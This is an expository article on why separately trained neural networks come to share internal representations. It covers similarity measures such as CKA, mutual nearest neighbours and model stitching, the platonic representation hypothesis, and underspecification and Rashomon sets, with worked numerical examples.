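# Model Capacity and Underspecification as Accounts of Why Neural Networks Come to Share Representations

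## What it means for two networks to share a representation

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Networks that started from different random numbers, and sometimes learned from different data, often produce lists that group the inputs in similar ways. In both networks, for example, the lists for pictures of dogs are close to one another and far from the lists for pictures of ships. Researchers began to measure this similarity in the mid-2010s, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) recounts, and a few studies have found more of it among more powerful models. The similarity needs explaining because training rewards a network for its outputs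 and places no explicit constraint on the numbers in between.

### Training, loss and capacity

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. The simplest layer only multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights (a matrix). Most networks in use also apply a nonlinear step, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in a layer's list belongs to one unit, or neuron. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

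Training searches for weights that make the loss small. The loss is a single number for how far the network's outputs fall short of the desired ones. For n examples with targets yᵢ and network outputs ŷᵢ, a common choice is the mean squared error,

L = (1/2n) Σᵢ ‖ŷᵢ − yᵢ‖²,

which is zero when every output hits its target. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts each of them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of this process, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs with different seeds yield two different networks from the same recipe.

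A network's architecture (how many layers it has, how many units are in each, and how they connect) determines which functions it can compute across all possible values of its weights. The set of these functions is the hypothesis class, and capacity is the size of that class. In practice, researchers vary capacity by changing the width of the layers, the number of layers, or the total number of weights, also called parameters.

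### Weights, representations and outputs

Two networks can differ in their weights, internal representations or outputs, and a difference at one level does not necessarily cause a difference at the next.

Weights are a poor guide to what a network does. Swapping two hidden units, together with the weights into and out of them, changes the weight tables but not the function the network computes. For this reason, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that connecting the first half of one network directly to the second half of another fails even when the two networks are identical except for the order of their units.

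A representation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a network assigns to an input at a given layer. One can treat it as a function f that maps each input x to a point f(x) in a space with one dimension per unit in the layer. For example, a layer with a thousand units maps each image to a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Researchers compare representations by comparing how these points are arranged.

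Outputs are easier to compare than representations because their meaning is fixed in advance. The number for "cat" stands for "cat" in both networks. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of several dozen measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish similarity of outputs (functional similarity) from similarity of representations. They note that if two classifiers behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the last layer accounts for the whole difference, but similar behavior doesn't show whether their representations are similar. Agreement on one set of inputs may also only mean that those inputs were easy.

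### Scores of alignment

Researchers can compare two networks' representations by checking whether both networks relate the same inputs to one another in similar ways. Given the words dog, cat, wolf and jellyfish, they find which words each network places close together, then check whether the two patterns match. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". Subtracting one network's vectors from the other's makes little sense, because unit 7 in the first network has no special connection to unit 7 in the second, and the layers may not even have the same width.

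The standard form of this pattern is the kernel, the table of inner products between the vectors of all pairs of inputs, K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩. The inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. Alignment is the degree to which the kernels of two networks agree, and two ways of scoring it recur in the literature.

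Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment, or CKA, as a way to compare networks. Let K and L be the kernels of two networks on the same n inputs, and let H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ be the matrix that subtracts averages, so that it does not matter where the cloud of points sits relative to zero. Then

HSIC(K, L) = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

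CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) ).

The first quantity, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, amounts to multiplying the two centred tables entry by entry and summing the results (tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal). It is large when pairs of inputs that are alike in one network are also alike in the other. The division scales the result to between 0 and 1, much as a correlation coefficient normalizes the comparison of two lists of numbers.

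The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, or mKNN, looks only at neighbourhoods. For each input i, let N(i) be the k inputs whose vectors lie closest to its own in one network, and M(i) the k closest in the other. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k.

An mKNN score of 1 means that every input has the same k nearest neighbours in both networks. CKA takes every pair of inputs into account, whereas mKNN considers only which inputs are among the k nearest, not their order. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) preferred mKNN, with k = 10, because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical.

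Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher freezes the weights of networks A and B, then trains one simple layer, usually linear, to connect A's early layers to B's later layers. If the stitched network performs about as well as B does alone, the two representations are compatible, apart from differences that the connecting layer can correct.

Bansal and colleagues call the rise in loss or error the stitching penalty. It is measured in plain units, such as percentage points of accuracy, and it ignores features that B's later layers don't use. However, a low penalty is weaker evidence that two representations are the same than it seems. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitches between distant layers of small image networks could still reach high accuracy. They suspect that the trainable layer finds another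 representation that works instead of matching the one B's layers expect. Networks that solve a task from different visual cues can also pass the test. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) start from this result to develop a stricter version of the test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Bansal and colleagues described two extremes for what training might produce. In the "snowflakes" scenario, many networks perform well, but their internal representations are incompatible. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representation.

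The platonic representation hypothesis adds to the Anna Karenina scenario a claim about what the networks converge on. Huh and colleagues propose that networks with different objectives, training data and even kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They define reality as the joint distribution over the events in the world that generate the data, which describes how likely those events are to occur together. A photograph and its caption are two projections of the same events, like the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave, and a network that models either projection well enough should recover some of the structure behind both. The hypothesis therefore covers comparisons between a vision model and a language model. One gives images to the first and their captions to the second, builds a kernel from each, and measures the alignment of the two kernels as usual.

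Huh and colleagues name three possible causes of shared representations. The multitask scaling hypothesis holds that fewer representations are available to networks that must solve many tasks, since a representation has to serve all of them at once. The capacity hypothesis holds that bigger models are more likely than smaller ones to converge to a shared representation. The simplicity bias hypothesis holds that deep networks tend toward simple fits to the data, and that this tendency grows stronger with size.

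The hypothesis describes a trend toward shared representations, and models are still far from full convergence. In the comparison of vision and language models, the mKNN score rose with the models' ability but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a sign of major differences. Interpreting the score also depends on what unrelated networks would score by chance. Huh and colleagues also concede that two models with access to different information cannot converge fully. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four researchers, told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong. He noted that the pictures and captions in their test set held very similar information by design, and that most data is hard to translate in this way.

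### Which differences count

Every alignment score is unaffected by some differences between representations. Klabunde and colleagues formalize this by choosing a group of transformations and calling two representations equivalent if some member of the group turns one into the other. A suitable measure then gives the same result before and after any of these transformations.

Reordering the units is the least controversial transformation on the list, because their numbering is arbitrary. Rotation mixes the units but preserves the distance and angle between any two inputs' vectors, so the kernel stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore both, along with uniform scaling, which multiplies every vector by the same number. But rotation matters when each axis has its own meaning. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations of this kind, in which an axis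 might be a scale from "bright" to "dark", and rotating them destroys the meaningful axes that a reader would want to compare.

The main dispute is whether to ignore differences due to invertible linear maps in general, which may stretch one direction and squeeze another in a way that a second linear map can undo. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer can undo the map. If a matrix A transforms the vectors X into XA, replacing the next layer's weights W with A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged. A measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of units that correlate best across the two networks, ignores all such maps.

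Kornblith and colleagues raise two objections to measures of this kind. First, they prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs in the comparison, such a measure gives every full-rank representation the same score. Second, they observe that training is sensitive to stretching, since gradient descent in a linear network learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks from different seeds tend to agree on which directions are large, and a measure that discards scale does not capture that agreement.

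Both sides' mathematics is correct, but the two groups of measures test different properties. One tests whether a linear readout could get the same information from both networks, and the other tests whether the inputs lie in the same arrangement in both. Two networks can therefore share a representation in the first sense but not in the second.

### A worked example

A linear network small enough to check by hand shows the gap. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and its task is to return its input unchanged. Its weight matrices are W1 = diag(a, b) and W2 = diag(1/a, 1/b), where diag(a, b) multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by b. For any non-zero a and b, the second layer undoes the first, so the output equals the input and the loss is zero.

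When a = b = 1, the hidden layer is a copy of the input. For the inputs O = (0, 0), P = (1, 0) and Q = (0, 2), P is then at distance 1 from O and Q is at distance 2, so the nearest neighbour of O is P. When a = 10 and b = 1, the hidden vector of P becomes (10, 0), at distance 10 from O, while Q stays at distance 2, so the nearest neighbour of O is now Q. The two networks still give the same output for every input.

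The scores disagree about this pair, as the definitions above imply:

| Measure | Ignores reordering and rotation | Ignores every invertible linear map | Result for the two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | yes | no | 0.49 |
| mKNN with k = 1 | yes | no | 0.67 |
| Mean canonical correlation (CCA) | yes | yes | 1 |
| Stitching with a linear layer | yes | yes | no penalty |

The neighbour score is two thirds because P and Q each keep O as their nearest neighbour and only O's nearest neighbour changes. The stitch succeeds because a single linear layer, diag(1/10, 1), turns the stretched hidden layer back into the plain one. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error of a stitched network in terms of kernel alignment, but the example shows that a perfect stitch does not imply that the kernels match. The example uses plain Euclidean distances, whereas Huh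 and colleagues scale each vector to length one when comparing vision and language models. That scaling would remove the effect for points on the axes, such as P and Q, but stretching one axis would still change the angles between most other points.

The matrices need not be diagonal. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyse two-layer linear networks in general and start from the same exchange: for any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ preserves the output. With the inputs as the columns of X, the kernel of the hidden layer changes from XᵀW1ᵀW1X to XᵀW1ᵀQᵀQW1X. The kernel is guaranteed to stay the same if QᵀQ is the identity matrix, meaning that Q is a rotation or a reflection, but other choices of Q can change it. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden vectors of one network in the shape of an elephant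 while the network still solved its task perfectly. Their analysis concerns which solutions exist and does not address whether training would reach a solution like this one.

Adding hidden units can also change a network's representation without changing its function. If the network with a = b = 1 gains a third hidden unit with incoming weights (10, 0) and outgoing weights of zero, the hidden vectors of O, P and Q become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 10) and (0, 2, 0). O is again nearest to Q, although the output has not changed. Braun and colleagues note that adding idle units like this one, or duplicating a unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the copies, also leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged. In the linear case, the third unit adds ways to compute each map but no new maps, since two hidden units already suffice for every linear map from the plane to itself.

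Huh and colleagues accept that larger models can fit the same data in more ways, but they expect these models to settle on fewer of them. Does making a network larger reduce or increase the freedom in its representation?

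## The case that larger models find a shared optimum

The argument that size reduces this freedom starts from what small models cannot compute. Suppose the quantity to predict is y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. One small model can compute only multiples of x₁, and another only multiples of x₂. With plenty of data, training brings the first model to x₁ and the second to x₂, so each has an average squared error of 1 and their outputs are uncorrelated. They disagree only because neither can compute the best answer, x₁ + x₂, and training brings both models to it once they are large enough to compute any weighted sum of the two inputs.

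Huh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to representations. They draw each hypothesis class as a region in a space of functions, with one optimum marked. Two small models end at different points because neither region contains the optimum, while two large models both reach it because both of their regions contain it.

### The premises

The argument depends on six premises, and Huh and colleagues do not treat them all alike:

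| Premise | Treatment by Huh and colleagues |
|---|---|
| An optimal representation exists | They suppose it, for "standard learning objectives" |
| It is unique, apart from harmless transformations | They leave it implicit |
| Larger classes are more likely to contain it | They state it |
| Training finds it more easily in larger classes | They state it without a separate argument |
| Different objectives share it | They state it as a condition |
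| The data are sufficient | They state it as a condition |

The conclusion depends most on the optimum being unique. If there were two optimal representations, larger classes would be more likely to contain both, and two large models could settle on different ones. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the hypothesis as convergence to the same representation "up to some transform", which leaves open how much the representations may differ. Researchers also don't agree on what the optimum is, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out.

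The premise about larger classes holds when the larger class contains the smaller one, because its best member is then at least as good as the smaller class's best. Adding hidden units to a network creates such a larger class, since the new units can have zero weights. The premise may not hold for two different architectures, even if one has many more parameters.

A model class may also contain a solution that training doesn't find. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies a type of linear network in which most of the lowest-loss solutions are not aligned, yet stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of data) finds aligned ones. The alignment in this model comes from the training procedure and could not have been predicted just from which solutions the class contains.

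### What low loss guarantees

One part of the argument holds without any claim about representations. Image classifiers and language models output a probability q(y | x) for each possible answer y. Their usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y | x) over the examples. If p is the true distribution of answers, the loss splits into two parts:

cross-entropy of q = entropy of p + KL(p ‖ q).

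The entropy is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the answers are partly random. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs, is the model's excess loss above that minimum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose two models, A and B, each have an excess loss of at most ε nats.

The total variation distance between two distributions, TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|, is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds it for each input:

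TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p ‖ q) / 2).

Because the square root is a concave function, the average distance over inputs is at most √(ε/2). The distance from A to B cannot exceed the distance from A to the truth plus the distance from the truth to B, so

average TV(A, B) ≤ 2√(ε/2) = √(2ε).

For ε = 0.02 the bound is 0.2, so the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most 20 percentage points on average over inputs. Halving the bound requires reducing the excess loss to a quarter of its value. At ε = 0.5 the bound reaches 1, which any two distributions satisfy, so weak models may disagree almost without limit.

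Model size affects the bound through ε. A larger class can contain a better predictor, and if training finds it, the upper limit on disagreement falls. This part of the capacity hypothesis is secure, but it applies only to averages over the training distribution. An average excess of 0.02 nats can consist of a full nat on 2% of the inputs and nothing on the rest, and the bound does not cover inputs from outside that distribution. In language modelling, ε is also hard to estimate because the entropy of real text is unknown.

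The bound also applies only to outputs. The two linear networks in the earlier example give the same output for every input but have different kernels. Their loss is already zero, so it cannot be lowered further to make the kernels match. Huh and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) that models with similar outputs also have similar internal activations. Given the example, this result can hold only under conditions that exclude such networks.

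Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models can learn the same mapping on the training data and still develop distinct internal representations. They write that a model with a million parameters might detect a dog quite differently from one with a billion. They address this with a separate hypothesis, simplicity bias. Without it, the capacity argument needs some other link from outputs to representations, such as an objective that scores the representation directly.

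### A candidate for the shared optimum

Huh and colleagues propose one concrete candidate for such an objective and derive its optimum. They imagine a world of discrete events that occur in sequence. An observation turns each event into a picture, a word or some other measurement. Observations are deterministic and one-to-one, so different events always produce different measurements.

The learner is contrastive, meaning that it learns by telling related pairs of observations from unrelated ones. Positive pairs are two observations that occurred close together in time. Negative pairs are two observations drawn independently. The learner's score for a pair is the inner product of the two vectors, ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩. Write P(x, x′) for the probability of the pair among positive pairs, P(x) for the overall frequency of x, and π for the share of positive pairs in training. Bayes' rule then gives the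 odds that a pair is positive:

odds = π P(x, x′) / [(1 − π) P(x) P(x′)].

The score that minimizes the loss is the logarithm of these odds:

⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ = log [P(x, x′) / (P(x) P(x′))] + log [π / (1 − π)].

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two observations. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for every pair, so the kernel of the optimal representation is the table of PMI values plus a constant. InfoNCE, a common loss in which the learner picks the true partner from a set of candidates, leads to the same kernel up to an offset and a scale.

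The last step uses the one-to-one assumption. If every event has exactly one picture and one word, two pictures occur together exactly as often as their events, and so do the two matching words. The PMI table is then the same for pictures, words and events, so a vision model and a language model share an optimal kernel.

A world with two equally frequent events, rain and sun, shows how this works. If 80% of nearby pairs show the same event, the probability is 0.4 for rain with rain and for sun with sun, and 0.1 for each mixed order. The PMI is then log(0.4/0.25) = 0.47 for matching events and log(0.1/0.25) = −0.92 for different ones. If five ninths of the training pairs are positive, the constant is log(5/4) = 0.22, and the inner products should be 0.69 and −0.69. A one-dimensional representation achieves this by placing rain at 0.83 and sun at −0.83. One model may learn this from photographs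 and another from words. Their signs may be opposite, but this reflection leaves the kernel unchanged.

The same world shows that an exact optimum need not exist. With equally many positive and negative pairs, the constant is zero, and the inner products would have to be 0.47 and −0.92. No vectors satisfy this, because the size of an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, here 0.47. InfoNCE avoids this particular problem because its loss does not depend on the constant. Huh and colleagues prove that some constant makes the table achievable if the world is smooth enough, meaning that the PMI values of different events lie in a narrow band and each event co-occurs with itself often enough. They call this condition somewhat strict and expect that it can be relaxed. An exact match may also take as many dimensions as there are distinct events, so the width of the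 representation matters to the argument.

Here the objective fixes the kernel up to a constant, because the loss depends on the inner products of the same vectors being compared. The general capacity argument lacks this uniqueness. But the result covers only the layer that the loss acts on. The network could still stretch the representation at an earlier layer and undo the stretch before the vectors reach the loss.

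The one-to-one assumption is harder to defend. If captions use "wet weather" for both rain and snow, the language model has one vector where the vision model has two, and their PMI tables no longer match. Huh and colleagues point out that words may fail to convey a total solar eclipse, and that the idea in the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to photograph. They accept that the derivation strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. As a starting point for a revised hypothesis, they propose that alignment rises to a cap set by the information the two inputs share and the capacity of each model.

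They also tested the idea on color. From 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels in small photographs, they computed how often colors occur together and turned the PMI values into a three-dimensional layout. They made similar layouts from language models' vectors for 20 color words. After rotation and scaling, the layouts from images and text resembled each other and the layout of human color perception. This supports the claim that images and text carry similar co-occurrence statistics about color. However, the image layout came directly from the PMI table, so the test does not show that a trained vision network would learn it. Color is also a favorable case because a color word conveys most of the information in a patch of color.

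### Whether different objectives share it

Even two contrastive objectives can have different optimal kernels. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified contrastive model that two learners with different objectives agree, given large samples, on the order of distances between inputs but differ in geometry. Each learns a different increasing function of the same relation. For example, if three pairs of observations occur together 2, 4 and 8 times as often as chance, the PMI objective assigns them inner products of 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, plus the constant. The spectral contrastive loss assigns them the ratio minus one, or 1, 3 and 7, if the representation has enough dimensions.

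The pairs have the same ranking under both losses but different spacing, so a neighbour score such as mKNN can be perfect while CKA falls short of 1. It is uncertain how far this holds in practice, because Shi and colleagues found that several of their predictions failed for networks that did not meet their theorems' assumptions.

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextures*, identify an optimum that a wider range of objectives has in common. They describe an objective by its context, the variable A that training pairs with each input x. The context may be a label, a distorted copy of the input, or a neighbouring point in a graph. It defines an operator T that takes a function g of the context and returns its expected value given the input:

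(Tg)(x) = E[g(A) | x].

With finitely many inputs and contexts, T is a matrix. Its leading singular vectors play the same role as the principal components of a data table, and they preserve most of the information about the context. In the rain-and-sun world, with a nearby event as the context, the leading nonconstant function is +1 for rain and −1 for sun, which is the PMI representation up to scale.

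Zhai and colleagues prove that a representation with d dimensions minimizes each of several losses exactly when its coordinates span the same space as the top d of these functions. The result covers classification with balanced classes, the spectral contrastive loss, a non-contrastive loss that pulls two views of an input together, and a method for embedding graphs. Denoising objectives, which train the network to restore a damaged input, and unbalanced classes both add a weighting that can shift the optimum.

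This makes the shared-objective premise precise but also narrows it. The objectives share an optimum if they share a context, and a new set of labels or distortions defines a new operator. Zhai and colleagues note that people design these contexts, which makes the optimum more subjective than an underlying reality. The theorem also determines only the space that the coordinates span, so two optimal representations can still differ by an invertible linear map, as in the worked example.

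A longer treatment of the theory, also titled *Contextures* (2025), equates "reality" with the operator's leading functions. It infers from the observed alignment between modalities that their usual contexts have similar leading functions, so this inference cannot be independent evidence for the cause of that alignment.

### Whether larger models get closer to it

Zhai and colleagues expect larger networks to come closer to the optimal space, because a larger network's hypothesis class includes more of the functions that could serve as coordinates. They tested this on a small public dataset of measurements of abalone, a shellfish. For each input, they drew the context at random from its 30 nearest neighbours. They computed the top 128 functions exactly, which gave them a known optimum, and compared it with what networks of different widths and depths learned from a non-contrastive loss. They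 trained each configuration from 15 random starting points.

With a good choice of width and depth, the canonical correlation score reached about 0.9 and mKNN exceeded 0.8. Before computing mKNN, Zhai and colleagues rescaled the representations to have equal variance in every direction, which removes the stretching that the theorem allows. Their mKNN value is therefore not comparable with the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models.

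Widening narrow networks brought them closer to the optimum, as the capacity hypothesis predicts, but the effect reversed beyond a certain width. Among networks with three hidden layers, alignment peaked at a width of 512. Adding depth also raised alignment at first and then lowered it. Wider networks can compute everything that narrower ones can, so a limit on what they can compute does not explain the decline. Zhai and colleagues suspect that larger networks are harder to optimize and end up further from the minimum after the same number of passes over the data. They did not report a longer training run, which would test this explanation. The experiment still separates two premises that the capacity hypothesis treats as going together, because a larger class can contain a better approximation while training becomes less likely to find it.

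### The Bayesian version

*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* avoids the difficulty of search by treating learning as Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner doesn't pick one setting of the weights. It starts with a prior probability for every setting θ and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Let θ* be the setting that best approximates the true distribution, and let Δ be the extra loss per example that θ has relative to θ*. After n examples,

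log [P(θ | data) / P(θ* | data)] ≈ log [P(θ) / P(θ*)] − nΔ.

If Δ is 0.01 nats, a thousand examples make θ about 22,000 times less probable relative to θ* than it was at the start. As the data grow, nearly all the probability collects on the settings with the lowest loss (posterior concentration). If a model is expressive enough, those settings reproduce the true distribution. Two such models with different architectures then learn the same function, and *An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* concludes that their representations align.

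This result applies only to sufficiently expressive models, which limits what it implies about size. A model class too small to contain the truth has its own best approximation, and more data only make the learner more certain of that approximation. As data accumulate, the posterior of a model limited to multiples of x₁ concentrates on x₁, while that of a model that can use both inputs concentrates on x₁ + x₂. The paper generalizes this in a "disunion theorem", under which models with different approximation abilities learn distinct representations, and the separation grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. More data can therefore make the representations of a small and a large model less alike. Once both models are expressive enough, further capacity plays no part in the argument, so the Bayesian version gives a reason for agreement to rise up to some size but not beyond it.

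Concentration also requires a positive Δ. The textbook theorem, as given in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses in Natural Sciences* (2010), assumes that a single parameter value gives the best approximation. Neural networks violate this assumption. In the worked example, Δ between the two linear networks is zero, so no amount of data changes their relative probability. The data single out a function, but the relative probabilities of the representations that compute it depend only on the prior.

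### Adding tasks instead of capacity

According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, fewer representations remain possible as more tasks add constraints. If Sᵢ is the set of representations in a fixed hypothesis class that are good enough for task i, then a representation that serves N tasks must lie in the intersection S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_N. Another task can remove representations from this intersection but cannot add any, whether or not there is a single optimum.

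The multitask hypothesis relies on added tasks shrinking the set of solutions, but added capacity can enlarge that set. If the class of functions expands while the tasks and the required loss stay the same, every earlier solution remains and the expansion may add new ones. The capacity hypothesis must therefore rely on larger models moving toward the best solution within the larger set. Huh and colleagues also count each training example as a constraint, and they regard next-word prediction as many tasks in one. Since larger models usually train on more data, a rise in alignment with size could come from either the added capacity or the added constraints. Separating the two requires varying model size while holding the data and tasks fixed.

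Ruling out some solutions does not necessarily make the remaining ones more alike. If solutions lie at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on a line, the average distance between two of them is 4.4. A new task that rules out the middle three leaves two solutions that are 10 apart. Adding tasks also cannot remove every difference between solutions. If each task's output is computed from a shared hidden layer by a separate linear map, that layer can be stretched without changing any output, because each map can be adjusted to undo the stretch.

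*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tests whether more tasks produce more alignment, using a small world built from the coordinates of 5,075 cities. Park trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or deciding whether two line segments cross. The networks saw city codes and answers but never the coordinates. Networks that each learned a single task formed quite different representations, which varied substantially even between seeds on the same task.

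Training on two or three tasks raised the average CKA between networks, even though Park compared only networks with no task in common. In three of the four layers he examined, the score levelled off at about 0.85. Most of the single-task networks had reached high accuracy, so poor performance does not explain their differences. Networks trained only on the crossing task could not learn it, and Park left that task out of the averages.

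The result is good evidence that task diversity can produce alignment, though Park calls it partial support because he did not compare architectures. It also goes beyond what counting solutions would predict, because two networks with disjoint tasks face different constraints, and narrowing the solutions available to each need not make them alike. The tasks shared an underlying map of cities, which fits Huh and colleagues' broader idea that networks come to represent the world that generates their data.

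Huh and colleagues trace the multitask argument to the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, who proposed that harder tasks have fewer solutions and called this contravariance. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) formalizes this idea. It builds on an earlier proof that two minimal systems that solve the same tasks almost perfectly must be related by an invertible map, and shows that this map is linear in networks with ReLU units or a smooth variant of them. The guarantee covers minimal solutions, which puts it in tension with the appeal to capacity, since a larger network has room for idle or duplicate units and so need not be minimal.

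## The case that larger classes hold more equally good models

A network with spare units can reach the same loss in many ways, and researchers who study underspecification start with these solutions. If the data are consistent with several answers, a model class that can express more of those answers contains more models that fit equally well, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

### The Rashomon effect

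In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) coined the term "Rashomon effect" for cases in which many different models describe the same data about equally well. He named it after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Breiman saw the effect in linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks. He trained a neural network 100 times on three-dimensional data, each time from different random starting weights, and found "32 distinct minima, each of which gave a different picture", with about equal test error (quoted in Hsu and Calmon, 2022, *Rashomon Capacity*).

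Breiman used the effect to argue against the common statistical practice of fitting one model and treating it as a description of how the data arose. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates his argument that if many different models are equally good, the data cannot show which of them generated the data. By the same reasoning, good performance does not establish that a neural network has any particular internal model.

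### Underspecified training

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) extended this observation to whole training pipelines. A pipeline takes training data, picks a function f from a class F by approximately minimizing the loss, and checks f on held-out examples from the same distribution. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many functions with similar held-out loss. The held-out test does not distinguish these functions, even if they behave very differently on other data.

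Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average length of an infection D. Infections at first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal this rate but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 per day if β = 1.2 per day and D = 1 day, but also if β = 0.25 per day and D = 20 days. However, the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which is 1.5% in the first case and 48% in the second. Even a model with two parameters can therefore be underspecified if the data are poor enough, and later case counts would remove the underspecification without any change to the model.

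D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in large networks by running the same training pipeline repeatedly and changing only the random seed. They first trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The fifty networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use test sets that differ from the training data in a chosen way. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times its value on the ordinary images. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was at best a weak predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

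The second experiment used a version of the language model BERT with 340 million parameters. BERT first learns to fill in missing words in a large body of text (pretraining), and then learns a specific task from labelled examples (fine-tuning). D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to decide whom a pronoun refers to, and all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on it.

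The stress test for this task used sentences that contain a profession and a pronoun. The wording determines whom the pronoun refers to, but a model can also guess from the gender people associate with the profession. For each model, the researchers correlated its preferences with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy on the main task barely predicted its correlation. Models from the same pretrained copy tended to have similar correlations, so both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed mattered.

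Both experiments show that one training procedure can produce models with equal scores and different behavior. They probably understate how many such models exist, because changing the seed finds only solutions that ordinary training reaches. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) searched more actively by training several models together with a penalty that pushed each model to respond to different changes in the input. A second penalty restricted these changes to ones that occur in natural images. Their method found predictive features that standard training ignored, and they report that different starting weights alone do not always produce models that differ much.

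### Fixed and moving thresholds

To ask how size affects the number of good models, one has to define "good". Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class F as all its models whose loss is within a margin θ of the best:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L\*(F) + θ }.

Here L(f) is the loss on the training data and L\*(F) is the lowest loss that any model in F achieves. They also define an "anchored" set, which replaces the moving threshold L\*(F) + θ with a fixed number η:

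R_anc(F, η) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ η }.

If a larger class G contains F, every model in F with a loss of at most η is also in G. The set of good models at a fixed threshold therefore cannot shrink as the class grows. This holds for any data and any training method, so it is the most secure part of the argument from underspecification.

If the threshold depends on the best loss in the class, enlarging the class can shrink the Rashomon set. Suppose F contains three models, with losses of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, and the margin is 0.05. The threshold is 0.35, so all three belong to the set. If G adds one model with a loss of 0.10, the threshold drops to 0.15 and only the new model remains.

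This choice has a large effect in the earlier task of predicting y = x₁ + x₂. A model that uses only x₁, with weight w₁, has an average squared error of (w₁ − 1)² + 1. A model that uses both inputs has an error of (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)². At a fixed threshold of 1.04, the small class allows values of w₁ from 0.8 to 1.2, and the large class allows every pair of weights within 1.02 of (1, 1). The greatest distance between the weights of two acceptable models rises from 0.4 to 2.04.

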